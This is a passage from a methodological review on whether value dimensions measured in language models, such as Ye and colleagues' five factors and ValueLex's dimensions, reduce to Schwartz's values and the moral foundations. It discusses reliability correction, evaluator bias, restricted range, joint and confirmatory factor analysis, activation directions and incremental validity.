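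| Pair | Observed | Alpha of the factor | Corrected, if the Schwartz score's reliability is .80 | Corrected, if it is .70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility and benevolence | .645 | .957 | .74 | .79 |
| Risk-Taking and security | −.779 | .919 | −.91 | −.97 |
| Rule-Following and security | .624 | .842 | .76 | .81 |
| Self-Competence and achievement | .655 | .761 | .84 | .90 |
| Rationality and universalism | .465 | .722 | .61 | .65 |

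Whether Self-Competence counts as distinct from achievement depends on the reliability of the achievement score, which is missing. If that reliability were .90, the corrected correlation would be .79, which most psychologists would accept as a sign of two distinct constructs. If it were .70, the corrected correlation would be .90, and many would call the two constructs the same.

The paper gives two conflicting intervals for the alpha of Self-Competence. If achievement's reliability is .80, the main table's interval (.732 to .787) gives a corrected correlation of .83 to .86. The appendix's interval (.346 to .481) gives a value above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and confirms that the appendix's interval is wrong.

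Correction also weakens the argument about Rationality. Ye and colleagues conclude that Rationality diverges because its correlations are below .5, but after correction its correlation with universalism rises above .6 in both columns. Rationality would still be far from identical to universalism, and a multiple regression is needed to find out how much of it several values explain together.

Researchers could estimate the missing reliability fairly easily by splitting each respondent's answers into two halves, scoring achievement from each half, and calculating the correlation *r* between the two scores. The reliability of the full score is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so halves that correlate at .67 imply a reliability of .80. Contreras used this method on human ratings of how models behave. For verbosity, correcting for unreliability raised the correlation between models' descriptions of themselves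 and the human ratings from .40 to .71.

However, the formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same answers or the same word contribute to both scores, the errors are partly shared and the correction exaggerates the overlap. Suppose leaving out "achievement" reduced the correlation for Self-Competence to .50. The remaining five values would have an alpha of about .73, and the corrected correlation would be about .66 instead of .84.

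### One evaluator on both sides

Ye and colleagues derived their factors from scores produced by a single evaluator model, ValueLlama, a small Llama model that the 2024 team trained to judge statements. Given a statement and the name of a value, ValueLlama first classifies whether the value is relevant to the statement. If it is, the statement's score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. For example, a statement with a .90 chance of supporting achievement and a .05 chance of opposing it scores .85. A respondent's score for a value is the average over all of the respondent's relevant statements.

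A lenient evaluator doesn't change correlations if it adds the same amount to every respondent's score. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Gemini found Schwartz's values in story morals much more often than GPT-4o did, particularly security, self-direction and achievement. This difference would distort a comparison of averages, but it would distort correlations only if Gemini raised some respondents' scores more than others', or if researchers used Gemini for some respondents and GPT-4o for the rest.

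A greater concern is that correlations between scores may come from the evaluator, ValueLlama, rather than from the respondents. If ValueLlama has learned that boldness and security are opposites, it may score security lower whenever an answer is bold, and the two scores will correlate negatively whatever the respondents value. In the 2024 paper, Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama did learn correlations between values in training, which they count as an advantage because they think it makes the measurements more coherent.

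Their own comparison shows that the correlations depend heavily on the scoring method. They took four pairs of values from different theories that should correlate positively, such as individualism with self-direction, and scored the same 17 models in three ways. The average correlation was .21 with questionnaires, −.01 with ValueBench, which turns questionnaire items into requests for advice, and .57 with ValueLlama. The higher figure could mean that ValueLlama measures the values better or that it reproduces what it learned about them, and 17 models are too few to draw firm conclusions from any single pair.

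Ye and colleagues also scored 791 blogs by human authors with ValueLlama and with an established dictionary that counts words related to each value. The two methods' scores for the same value should correlate highly, but the highest correlation was .14, for achievement, and the average over the ten values was .07. Counting words is a crude method, and they give examples where it misreads a blog, so much of the disagreement may come from the dictionary. Still, when two methods agree this little about achievement, a correlation of .655 within one method is weak evidence about the constructs.

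Another language model might also give different results. When Chetvergov and colleagues had ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini label the same Russian texts, GPT-4.1-mini matched only 36 percent of ValueLlama's labels for achievement, 40 percent for security and 28 percent for benevolence. Many of the texts were hard to classify, and GPT-4.1-mini could answer "none", so agreement on clearer texts would probably be higher.

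Errors like these can create a Schwartz-like pattern. In the main test by Chetvergov and colleagues, 50.9 percent of the models' errors were between neighboring values on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4 percent expected from how often each model used each label. An evaluator that confuses neighboring values gives them similar scores, so those scores will correlate even if the respondents' values have no such structure. Many models mislabeled conformity as security, which may explain why Rule-Following correlates more with security than with conformity. Social Responsibility, which includes equity and democracy, similarly correlates more with benevolence than with universalism.

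A related problem is halo, in which a rater's overall impression affects ratings that should be separate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed about 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o of other models' answers. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about .8 on one factor, and the loadings imply that GPT-4o's ratings of correctness and style correlated at about .81. Halo doesn't explain all of that correlation, because good answers are often well written too.

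Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two in scores for student essays. Scoring each aspect of an essay in a separate call roughly halved the halo, from a median of .31 to .16 across six models. ValueLlama already judges one value at a time, which should reduce halo. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained human raters, so replacing ValueLlama with one person who scores everything would not necessarily be an improvement.

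It would be better to have two evaluators each score both sets of dimensions. The researcher could then correlate one evaluator's Self-Competence scores with the other's achievement scores. If the correlation fell from .655 to .30, the use of a single evaluator would probably account for much of the original figure, although disagreement between the two evaluators would also lower the correlation somewhat. The correlation between their achievement scores would indicate how much of the drop to expect from disagreement alone.

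At least one of the evaluators should be human if possible, because language models can share errors. In Contreras's study of 25 models, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people, though the difference was barely significant. *The Proxy Presumption* suggests rewriting the texts to a similar length and tone before scoring them, which would keep a long or enthusiastic answer from raising several scores at once.

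Desai and colleagues found similar effects of method in AI benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Model rankings on one social bias test were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

### Few models, with similar values

The correlation of .655 between Self-Competence and achievement would have a 95 percent interval of .61 to .70 if all 693 respondents were independent. If only the 33 models count as independent, the interval would be .40 to .82. The prompts may matter even more than the models, because most of them specify which value the model should hold. If only the 21 prompts count as independent, the interval would be .31 to .85.

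These intervals are rough, but they affect what we can conclude from the table. If we count 33 models and correct for 50 tests, eight of the correlations remain significant. Five of these involve Risk-Taking, and the .465 correlation between Rationality and universalism is not one of the eight. A significant correlation is probably not zero, but that doesn't show that two dimensions are identical. If the whole interval has to lie above .90 to accept identity or below .80 to reject it, all five pairs in the table of corrected correlations remain undecided. For Self-Competence and achievement, the corrected interval would run from about .52 to beyond 1.

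Correlations also shrink when respondents differ little, a problem psychologists call restricted range. Ordinary assistants seem to be similar in many of their values. When the 2024 team scored 17 models without value-anchoring prompts, every model scored as supporting achievement, security, benevolence, universalism, self-direction and stimulation, and as opposing conformity. About 96 percent of the relevant statements supported achievement.

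The standard formula for restricted range shows how large the effect can be. Let *u* be the standard deviation of one score in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation in the wider group. A correlation of *r* in the wider group becomes

*r u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

in the narrower one. If achievement varied half as much among ordinary assistants as among the 693 respondents, .655 would fall to about .40, even though nothing about the two constructs had changed. The anchoring prompts have the opposite effect, because they widen the range along Schwartz's own values.

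So a study of ordinary assistants could find a low correlation where Ye and colleagues found a high one, and both results could be accurate for their respondents. Researchers should report the standard deviation of every score and not take a low correlation among very similar models as a sign that a dimension is new.

### Average scores are not correlations

Biedma and colleagues also measured models on both sets of dimensions, but their method cannot test whether one set reduces to the other. They had models complete 50 sentences, such as "My greatest worry is...", and GPT-4 rated how far each completion agreed with a value. They then profiled GPT-4, Mistral-Large and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Schwartz's values, the ValueLex subdimensions and the moral foundations. They found that sanctity, loyalty, hedonism and tradition had little relevance to the models, and they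 take this as a reason to give models a value system of their own.

The profiles show each model's priorities, or how high it scores on each value, but reduction depends on whether models that score higher on one dimension also score higher on another. Suppose three models score .1, .2 and .3 on hedonism and .7, .8 and .9 on Competence. Their Competence scores are much higher, but the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. If the Competence scores were .3, .2 and .1 instead, both dimensions would average .2 and the correlation would be −1.

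A low average therefore doesn't show that a human framework fails to describe models. Schwartz's theory can still describe a person who cares nothing for tradition, by a low score on that value. Low scores on sanctity would be a problem for the framework only if every model scored the same, because sanctity then couldn't explain any differences between models.

The choice of sentence beginnings may also have affected the profiles. Biedma and colleagues chose the 50 beginnings partly because they might bring out the ValueLex dimensions. The list includes "Being transparent...", "Feeling empathy..." and "Privacy to me...", but no beginning mentions religion, custom or purity. If they used the same beginnings for all three sets of values, sanctity and tradition had fewer chances to appear.

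Three models are also too few, because even a correlation of .99 would not be statistically significant. Biedma and colleagues scored more than 30 models on their own subdimensions. Scoring all of them on the human frameworks as well would have allowed a meaningful test of the correlation.

### The missing moral foundations

Ye and colleagues compared their factors only with Schwartz's values. No study seems to have correlated a model-derived dimension with the moral foundations, so there is no direct evidence on whether these dimensions reduce to them. The Social Responsibility factor might correlate more strongly with the care or fairness foundation than with Schwartz's benevolence.

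We cannot infer a dimension's correlations with the moral foundations from its correlations with Schwartz's values. For example, Risk-Taking correlates −.779 with Schwartz's security value. If security correlated .50 with the authority foundation in the same models, the correlation between Risk-Taking and authority could still be anywhere from −.93 to .15.

The closest existing work, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), correlates the foundations with each other. It reports the strongest correlations among loyalty, authority and sanctity, as the theory predicts. But care was not strongly correlated with fairness, while it was strongly correlated with authority and sanctity. The paper suggests that this is because all developers try to prevent toxic output. If so, a dimension such as Character might correlate with authority and sanctity only because it correlates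 with care. A researcher who looked only at its highest correlation could then match it to the wrong foundation.

Low reliability may be a problem here too. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier study that gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 and found reasonable validity but low reliability. Both models are old, so reliability would need to be checked with current ones. If care had a reliability of .50 and Character one of .80, a true correlation of .80 between them would appear as only .51.

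A first test may be possible with existing data, because Yao and colleagues have already scored 33 models on the ValueLex subdimensions, Schwartz's values and moral foundations. Correlating those scores would give the first such correlations for Competence, Character and Integrity. The confidence intervals would be wide, but each respondent would be a separate model.

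## Factor-analyzing both instruments together

A correlation between two total scores doesn't show which items produce it. If models' Integrity scores correlate at .47 with both conformity and benevolence, some Integrity items might belong with conformity and the rest with benevolence, which would make Integrity a mixture of two human values. Or all the items might measure a single separate dimension that is related to both. A joint factor analysis can distinguish these possibilities because it pools the items from both instruments and estimates their underlying factors together.

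### Two results behind the same correlations

The two tables below give invented loadings for nine items, three each for conformity, benevolence and Integrity. Real loadings would be less tidy. In both tables, the conformity and benevolence factors correlate at .30.

In the first invented result, Integrity is a mixture:

| Item | Written for | Conformity factor | Benevolence factor |
|---|---|---|---|
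| Follows rules when nobody checks | Conformity | .70 | .00 |
| Obeys the law | Conformity | .70 | .00 |
| Meets formal obligations | Conformity | .70 | .00 |
| Helps people close to it | Benevolence | .00 | .70 |
| Cares about others' wellbeing | Benevolence | .00 | .70 |
| Is someone others can rely on | Benevolence | .00 | .70 |
| Admits its mistakes | Integrity | .50 | .00 |
| Keeps confidences | Integrity | .00 | .50 |
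| Is open about its limits | Integrity | .35 | .35 |

In the other invented result, Integrity has its own factor, which correlates at .63 with each of the human factors:

| Items | Conformity factor | Benevolence factor | Integrity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conformity items | .70 | .00 | .00 |
| Three benevolence items | .00 | .70 | .00 |
| Three Integrity items | .00 | .00 | .70 |

The total Integrity score correlates at .47 with both conformity and benevolence, whether Integrity is a mixture of those two human factors or has its own factor. In the mixture, the two human factors account for everything the Integrity items have in common. When Integrity has its own factor, they together explain 61 percent of that factor's variance, and the Integrity items correlate with each other at .49. A mixture with the same links to the human factors would produce a correlation of only about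 .30 between the items.

Alpha for the Integrity items is .39 in the mixture and .74 on their own factor. The first figure is low because the items in the mixture measure different values, but a researcher who saw only that figure might attribute it to noisy items and correct for the noise.

### Running the analysis

Ye and colleagues aim for at least five respondents per variable. Their 92 values, Schwartz's 57 items and the 36 items of the MFQ-2 add up to 185 variables, so analyzing them all together would take at least 925 respondents. With only 33 models, about 850 of the 17,020 pairs would correlate beyond ±.34 by chance. Testing one dimension at a time against the few human values it most resembles is more realistic. By the same rule, the nine-item example needs at least 45 models, but a few hundred would be much safer because there are three items per factor and the loadings are modest.

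Before adding new items, researchers should check that the human items form their usual factors in models. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, explains this requirement as measurement invariance, meaning that respondents with the same level of a trait should give the same distribution of answers regardless of group. If the achievement items don't correlate with each other in models, Competence's failure to load with them is weak evidence that it is separate from achievement. A good alpha is not enough to establish that the items form their usual factors. Contreras describes earlier work in which three models answered a Big Five questionnaire and the human factor model fit very badly, even where alpha was good.

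The next decision is how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors that account for more variance than the corresponding factors in the random data. This guards against noise, but it can miss a model-derived dimension that has its own factor. When Integrity has its own factor in the invented example, the third-largest component accounts for only .87 times as much variance as a single item. In random data with nine items, the third-largest component would normally account for more variance than a single item. Parallel analysis would therefore keep two factors, and Integrity would look like a mixture even though it isn't one.

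Rotation turns the factors so that each item loads on as few of them as possible. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, while an orthogonal one, such as varimax, keeps them uncorrelated. Values that lie near each other on Schwartz's circle correlate, so the rotation should be oblique. With varimax, the items of an Integrity factor that correlates at .63 with conformity would load on both factors, and Integrity would again look more like a mixture than it is.

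Because of these problems, the main test should be a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance and measures how well they reproduce the correlations between items. To test whether Integrity reduces to the human factors, the researcher compares a version in which the Integrity items load only on those factors with one that adds an Integrity factor. To test whether Competence is the same as achievement, the researcher compares a version with one factor for both sets of items with one that has two correlated factors. The version with more factors always fits at least as well, so it supports a separate factor only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce and reaches a threshold chosen beforehand.

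The human side of the model should allow some cross-loadings. Han and colleagues found that each item in the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire correlates with 2.62 of his values on average. This overlap alone would make a model that ties each item to a single value fit badly, and an extra factor might then improve the fit by accounting for the overlap.

### Agreeableness and scoring method

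Models' tendency to agree with almost anything could overwhelm the analysis. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological instruments to 56 models. Scores on items worded in favor of a trait and scores on items worded against it were negatively correlated in people (−.69 to −.82) but positively correlated in models (.61 to .81). Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

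If 85 percent of the variance is agreeableness, nearly every item will load on one large factor, and any new dimension will appear to reduce to any human one. Reversed items can also produce misleading factors. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that human instruments given to models often split into factors that reflect scoring direction.

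The remedy is to add a factor on which all items can load and to include both a statement and its opposite for each construct. Without the opposites, a model that agrees with every statement can't be distinguished from one that holds all the values. Another option is to have respondents rank the items, which prevents them from endorsing all of them equally.

The analysis also needs a separate factor for scoring method. If an evaluator model scores Integrity from advice while a questionnaire measures conformity, the Integrity items might form a separate factor only because they share an evaluator. To separate method from content, researchers need to measure at least some of the constructs both ways.

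Prompting a model to adopt human personas can reproduce a human factor structure. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a model to simulate the answers of a human population, and the intended factors fit fairly well. But this is mainly evidence that the model can imitate how people's answers vary, not evidence of how models themselves vary.

### The closest existing studies

No published study seems to have factor-analyzed model-derived and human items together with models as respondents. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) comes close for the human items, since it gave both Schwartz's questionnaire and the MFQ-1 to the same models under randomly generated personas. Adding items for Competence or Integrity to such a study would produce data suited to a joint factor analysis, although the differences between respondents would still come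 mostly from the personas.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* has the advantage of forced ranking. People and models sorted its 140 statements into nine columns with a fixed number of places in each, so they couldn't agree with everything. But its factor analysis groups people who sorted the statements similarly, not correlated statements. The 35 people fell into three groups, labeled Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability, and each group's viewpoint combines many values. The 240 sorts by models came from only 12 models, far too few for factoring 140 statements, and none of the statements was written for a model-derived dimension.

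### What the confirmatory analysis by Ye and colleagues tests

Ye and colleagues ran a confirmatory factor analysis to compare their system with Schwartz's, and they conclude that theirs better captures the values behind models' output. However, they used only their own values as items, sorting them under Schwartz's headings by embedding similarity. The analysis includes no separate measure of achievement or benevolence, so it cannot show whether Self-Competence and achievement share a factor.

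| Grouping | Factors | CFI | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's higher-order groups | 4 | .56 | .10 | 340 |
| Schwartz's basic values | 10 | .23 | .11 | 324 |
| The new system | 5 | .68 | .12 | 265 |
| Usual standard for good fit | | .95 or more | .06 or less | lower is better |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than one in which all items are unrelated, and its best possible value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's simplicity, so lower is better. None of the three groupings comes close to the standard for either index. The new system has the best CFI but the worst RMSEA, so the claim that it fits better depends on which index is used.

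Even a clearly better fit would not rule out reduction. If openness and conservation form a single axis in models, as Risk-Taking suggests, one factor for that axis could fit better than a separate group for each, although the axis would still be Schwartz's.

The comparison also seems to use different items for the two systems, with 123 for Schwartz's four groups and 92 for the new system. These counts can be inferred from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which differ by *k*(ln *n* − 2), where *k* is the number of estimated parameters and *n* is the number of respondents. With 693 respondents, the reported difference of 1,144 for Schwartz's groups gives a *k* of 252, which matches four correlated factors and 123 items (123 loadings, 123 error variances and six correlations). The difference of 880 for the new system gives a *k* of 194, which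 matches five factors and 92 items.

Schwartz's groups apparently had to account for all 123 values, while the new system had to account for only the 92 left after Ye and colleagues dropped 31 for unclear loadings or low reliability. This gave the new system a considerable advantage. A fair comparison would use the same values for both, either the 92 or all 123.

Ye and colleagues may also have left most of the correlations between values out of their ten-value model, although these correlations are central to Schwartz's theory. Ten correlated factors for 123 items would require estimating 291 quantities, but the reported figures imply only about 251. The model's CFI of .23 is therefore poor evidence against Schwartz's ten values.

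The AIC values should not be used to compare the models. The ten-value model fits worse than the four-group model on both other measures and estimates almost as many quantities, yet its AIC is better. This could happen if the software subtracted misfit instead of adding it, which would make AIC improve as fit got worse. Calculating RMSEA from the AIC values on that assumption gives the reported figures for both the four-group model (.10) and the new system (.12), so the mistake seems likely.

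Ye and colleagues built their system on half of the data and tested it on the other half, which is good practice in principle. They also bootstrapped the data to reach five data points per variable, but drawing the same respondents again adds rows, not information. The calculation above works for the new system only with an *n* of 693, about twice the size of the held-out half, so the test data probably contained many duplicates.

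Duplicates can also make a model look worse. If Ye and colleagues drew 693 rows from about 346 respondents, even a perfect model would have an RMSEA of about .05, because the resampling adds noise. The new system's slightly worse RMSEA may therefore be an artifact of the resampling.

A more serious weakness is that the two halves were probably not independent. If the split was random, nearly every model and value-anchoring prompt appeared in both, so a factor created by the prompts would also fit the held-out half. Holding out whole models and prompts would be a much stronger test.

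### Do the dimensions conflict?

Biedma and colleagues concluded that their dimensions don't conflict, and suggest that models lack the personal motives that make achievement and benevolence compete in people. Ye and colleagues did find opposition, and place their five factors on a circle with Risk-Taking across from Rule-Following.

If Competence were self-enhancement and Character were self-transcendence, Schwartz's theory would predict that models high on one tend to be low on the other, relative to their other values. A real absence of this tendency would be evidence against that mapping. It would not show that either dimension is new, because many pairs of human values are roughly unrelated, and Competence could be a blend of some of those values.

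But the evidence that the dimensions don't conflict is weak. A model can list any two words together. Biedma and colleagues also report that larger models score higher on Competence and slightly lower on the other dimensions. They call this a possible trade-off, which fits poorly with their claim that the dimensions don't conflict.

A tendency to endorse everything can also hide the opposition between two values. Suppose their scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −.40. If this tendency adds .80 to the variance of each score, the correlation becomes (−.40 + .80)/1.80, or .22, and the opposed values look mildly compatible. A joint analysis with a general factor could recover the negative correlation.

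The circle that Ye and colleagues found is also weaker evidence than it looks. They used Browne's model, a standard one for circular data. For five dimensions, its unrestricted form estimates at least ten quantities: four positions on the circle, five figures for how closely each dimension follows it, and one for how quickly correlations fall with distance. Five dimensions have only ten correlations between them, so the model can fit almost any pattern. Most of the prompts also came from Schwartz's circle, so some opposition was to be expected.

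The test of reduction is whether the new dimensions fall on the *same* circle as Schwartz's values. Forming a circle of their own would not establish it, because psychologists also arrange moods and ways of dealing with other people in circles, and those are not values. Ye and colleagues have scores for both sets, so they could fit one circle to all fifteen dimensions. The model would estimate about 30 quantities from 105 correlations, which leaves many ways for the data to contradict it. A dimension that fit the joint circle closely would probably be a position between existing values, while one that fit poorly would be a better candidate for something outside Schwartz's theory.

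### Poor fit in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Adding the moral foundations to a joint analysis introduces a measurement problem already seen in research on people. Zakharin and Bates tested the five-foundation model of the MFQ-1 on 2,039 people in the United Kingdom and found a CFI of .724 and an RMSEA of .074. The new system's CFI of .68 is not much lower, although its RMSEA is considerably worse.

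Much of the misfit came from the questionnaire's format rather than its moral content. Adding one factor for each of the two formats, relevance and agreement, raised the CFI to .839 without changing the foundations. Zakharin and Bates then developed their model on half of the sample, where the CFI started at .843. Adding factors for the individualizing and binding groups raised it to .901, two additional foundations raised it to .918, and two general factors raised it to .963. The general factors improved the CFI by .045, compared with .017 for the new foundations, though these figures depend on the order in which the factors were added.

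One of the general factors separates left-leaning from right-leaning answers, and the other raises or lowers all answers together. This second factor could be overall moral concern or a habit of agreeing. Zakharin and Bates could not tell which, because all the items are scored in the same direction. The final model fit about as well in the other half of the sample (.956), but less well among Chinese students (.932).

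Before adding Integrity or Character items to a joint analysis, researchers need a model that fits the moral foundations items alone. Otherwise, an apparent Integrity factor might only reflect differences in question format. The MFQ-2 avoids this particular problem because it uses a single format.

### Moral foundations inside models

Two studies from 2026 looked for the moral foundations in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A concept can correspond to a direction in these numbers, so text about care might shift them one way and text about authority another. Because this method doesn't use questionnaires, it avoids models' tendency to agree with questionnaire items.

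*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used pairs of similar sentences, one expressing a moral concern and the other neutral. For each of six foundations (the original five plus liberty), a simple classifier learned the direction that separates the two kinds of sentence. In a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, the six directions were clearly distinct but had something in common, with an average cosine similarity of .26, compared with .013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The common part might be moral content or just emotional charge. The study did not separate the two.

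*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also found distinct directions for the five original foundations in 14 models from four families. But the loyalty and authority directions nearly coincided in all 14 models, and the fairness direction was closer to authority than to care in 12. Neither study recovered the individualizing and binding groups, although Reblitz-Richardson's test had too few foundations to detect them reliably.

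Separate directions do not imply separate factors, however, because a direction distinguishes kinds of text within one model, while a factor describes how respondents differ. Every model might represent care and fairness separately even if the models that score high on one always score high on the other. The classifiers also easily learned directions for tense and topic, so a direction for Competence would show only that models recognize competence in text.

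When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations for moral sentences without using the foundation labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations. Agreement peaked at .032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, even though the classifiers could identify each foundation almost perfectly. A model may therefore represent loyalty or achievement even when unlabeled clustering doesn't recover them. This limitation also applies to ValueLex, whose dimensions come partly from such clustering.

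Yu and colleagues also changed models' activations along each foundation's direction while the models answered questionnaires. Scores on that foundation moved as intended in nearly every case. Scores on Schwartz's values also moved in the directions the theories predict, so the two human frameworks seem to share some mechanisms inside models. Researchers could run the same test with a direction for Integrity. If strengthening it raised conformity and benevolence scores every time, that would suggest a shared mechanism, but part of Integrity could still be distinct from those values.

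Reblitz-Richardson's work on moral dilemmas offers a way to measure how much of a direction for Integrity lies within the space of Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. For sentences in which two foundations conflict, the directions of those two foundations accounted for about 12 percent of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for unrelated foundations. A large remainder for Integrity would need careful interpretation, though, because much of the remainder in the dilemmas probably reflected the style of the sentences. Integrity sentences should therefore match the human-value sentences in style as closely as possible.

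## Measuring what the human frameworks leave unexplained

To test whether a new dimension is a blend of human values and foundations, researchers need to know how much of its reliable variance all the human scores together leave unexplained. No study seems to have published that figure for a model-derived dimension, but the correlations from Ye and colleagues set limits on it for their five factors, including Rationality.

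### Reliable variance minus explained variance

Multiple regression finds the weights for the human scores that bring their weighted sum as close as possible to the new score. The squared correlation between that sum and the new score is *R*², the share of variance that the human scores explain together. The leftover is then

leftover = reliability of the new score − *R*².

If a Competence score has a reliability of .80, 20 percent of its variance is error. If the human scores explain 55 percent of the variance, the remaining 25 percent is reliable but unexplained. The human scores then explain 69 percent of the reliable variance (55 of 80 points), which is below the 81 percent standard for a blend.

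The formula overstates the leftover when the human scores also contain measurement error. Suppose Rationality and universalism were the same thing, and their scores had reliabilities of .722 and .80, respectively. Universalism would then explain .722 × .80, or 58 percent, of the variance in Rationality, and the formula would give a leftover of 14 percent when the true leftover was zero. With one human score, the researcher can correct this by dividing *R*² by that score's reliability. With several, the researcher needs a model that estimates the factors behind the scores and runs the regression on those factors.

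Some of the unexplained variance may also come from the evaluator model's scoring tendencies. Cronbach's alpha counts these as reliable variance, and no human value will explain them. Using the agreement between two different evaluators as the reliability estimate would remove most of this variance.

### How much of Rationality is left over

The sum of five uncorrelated values with equal variance would correlate only .45 with each of them, so Rationality's correlations below .5 need not be the sign of divergence that Ye and colleagues take them to be.

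Rationality's highest correlation is .465, with universalism. The ten values together therefore explain at least 22 percent (.465²) of Rationality's variance, since adding predictors can't lower *R*² in the same data. If the ten values were uncorrelated with each other, they would explain 42 percent, the sum of their squared correlations with Rationality.

However, the Schwartz scores must overlap a great deal, because the same sum for Risk-Taking is 250 percent, and it couldn't exceed 100 percent if the scores were uncorrelated. The true figure for Rationality could therefore be above or below 42 percent. Calculating it requires the correlations among the ten scores, which the paper doesn't give.

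Two predictors are enough to show how much these correlations matter. For correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the new score, and *r*₁₂ with each other,

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²).

After universalism, Rationality correlates most strongly with hedonism (−.272). The table shows the result for three possible correlations between universalism and hedonism, with Rationality's alpha of .722 as its reliability.

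| Correlation between universalism and hedonism | Variance in Rationality explained by both | Leftover |
|---|---|---|
| −.3 | 24% | 49% |
| 0 | 29% | 43% |
| .3 | 40% | 32% |

The explained share rises with the correlation because the two values are related to Rationality in opposite directions. If respondents high in universalism also tend to be high in hedonism, hedonism partly masks the link between universalism and Rationality until the regression includes both scores.

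Scores in a 2024 paper by Ye and colleagues give some evidence about which row applies. Across 17 models that answered without value-anchoring prompts, universalism and hedonism correlate at about −.32, which would put the explained share at 23 percent. But with so few models, the 95 percent interval runs from −.69 to .19, and the later study's anchoring prompts could easily have changed the correlation. Among 762 German adults, the corresponding correlation was .15, which would give 34 percent.

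The same subtraction gives an upper limit on the unexplained part of each of the five factors, because the table counts only what the best single Schwartz value explains.

| Factor | Alpha | Explained by the best single value | Largest possible leftover | As a share of reliable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | .957 | 42% | 54% | 57% |
| Risk-Taking | .919 | 61% | 31% | 34% |
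| Rule-Following | .842 | 39% | 45% | 54% |
| Self-Competence | .761 | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Rationality | .722 | 22% | 51% | 70% |

So at most about half of the variance in Rationality can be both reliable and unexplained. The limit is slightly higher for Social Responsibility, even though Ye and colleagues cite it as an example of similarity to people. The limits for Self-Competence and Risk-Taking are probably too low, because those factors share words with the Schwartz values that explain them best.

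Correcting the human scores for measurement error would lower all of these limits. With a reliability of .80 for universalism, the share of Rationality it explains rises from 22 to 27 percent. Adding the moral foundations, which Ye and colleagues did not measure, might also lower the limits.

Rationality would need an *R*² of about .58 to count as a blend by the 81 percent standard. Universalism and hedonism could reach that by themselves only if they correlated at about .53, and their correlation is nowhere near that in either the 17 models or the German adults. But eight other values could also contribute, so the published figures support "diverges" no better than "reduces". Finding out what else Rationality might be would require comparing it with human constructs outside the two frameworks.

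### Gains in predicting an outcome

The part of a value dimension that the human frameworks leave unexplained may be reliable but not help predict anything. Researchers therefore test its incremental validity, which is how much adding a new measure to existing ones improves the prediction of an outcome.

Measurement error can easily produce such gains by accident. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of .40, reduced it only to .33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to predict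 deaths after controlling for the heat ratings in 92 percent of the runs.

A noisy achievement score is like the heat ratings. If achievement affects an outcome and Competence is only correlated with achievement, Competence will still seem to explain some of the outcome that achievement doesn't, because the score captures only part of achievement.

Larger samples make this worse because smaller false gains become detectable. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, two scores measure the same trait with a reliability of .80, and the trait correlates .50 with the outcome. With 300 respondents, both scores are significant predictors more than 65 percent of the time. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the scores measure two different constructs.

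Structural equation models, which estimate measurement error along with the regression, largely avoid these false gains. Westfall and Yarkoni demonstrate this with data from 604 people who had taken two personality tests and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behavior. Both tests measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two tests' scores for the same trait often seemed to predict a behavior independently, but in structural equation models they almost never did.

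One of the two tests also measures a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which the test's developers thought the older five-trait model missed. Honesty-humility still predicted some behaviors beyond what the five older traits predicted when the analysis accounted for measurement error, as a new value dimension should. But this result could depend on how reliable the scores were. In a simplified analysis of illegal drug use, honesty-humility improved the prediction only if the scores had a reliability of at least .78, and the estimated reliabilities averaged .74.

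The correction also requires far more respondents, and Ye and colleagues had only 33 models. Suppose the new dimension's true correlation with the outcome, after controlling for a closely related human value, is .30. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a study needs about 80 respondents if the human value is measured perfectly, 180 if its reliability is .80, and 1,200 if its reliability is .40.

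### How psychologists have compared value models

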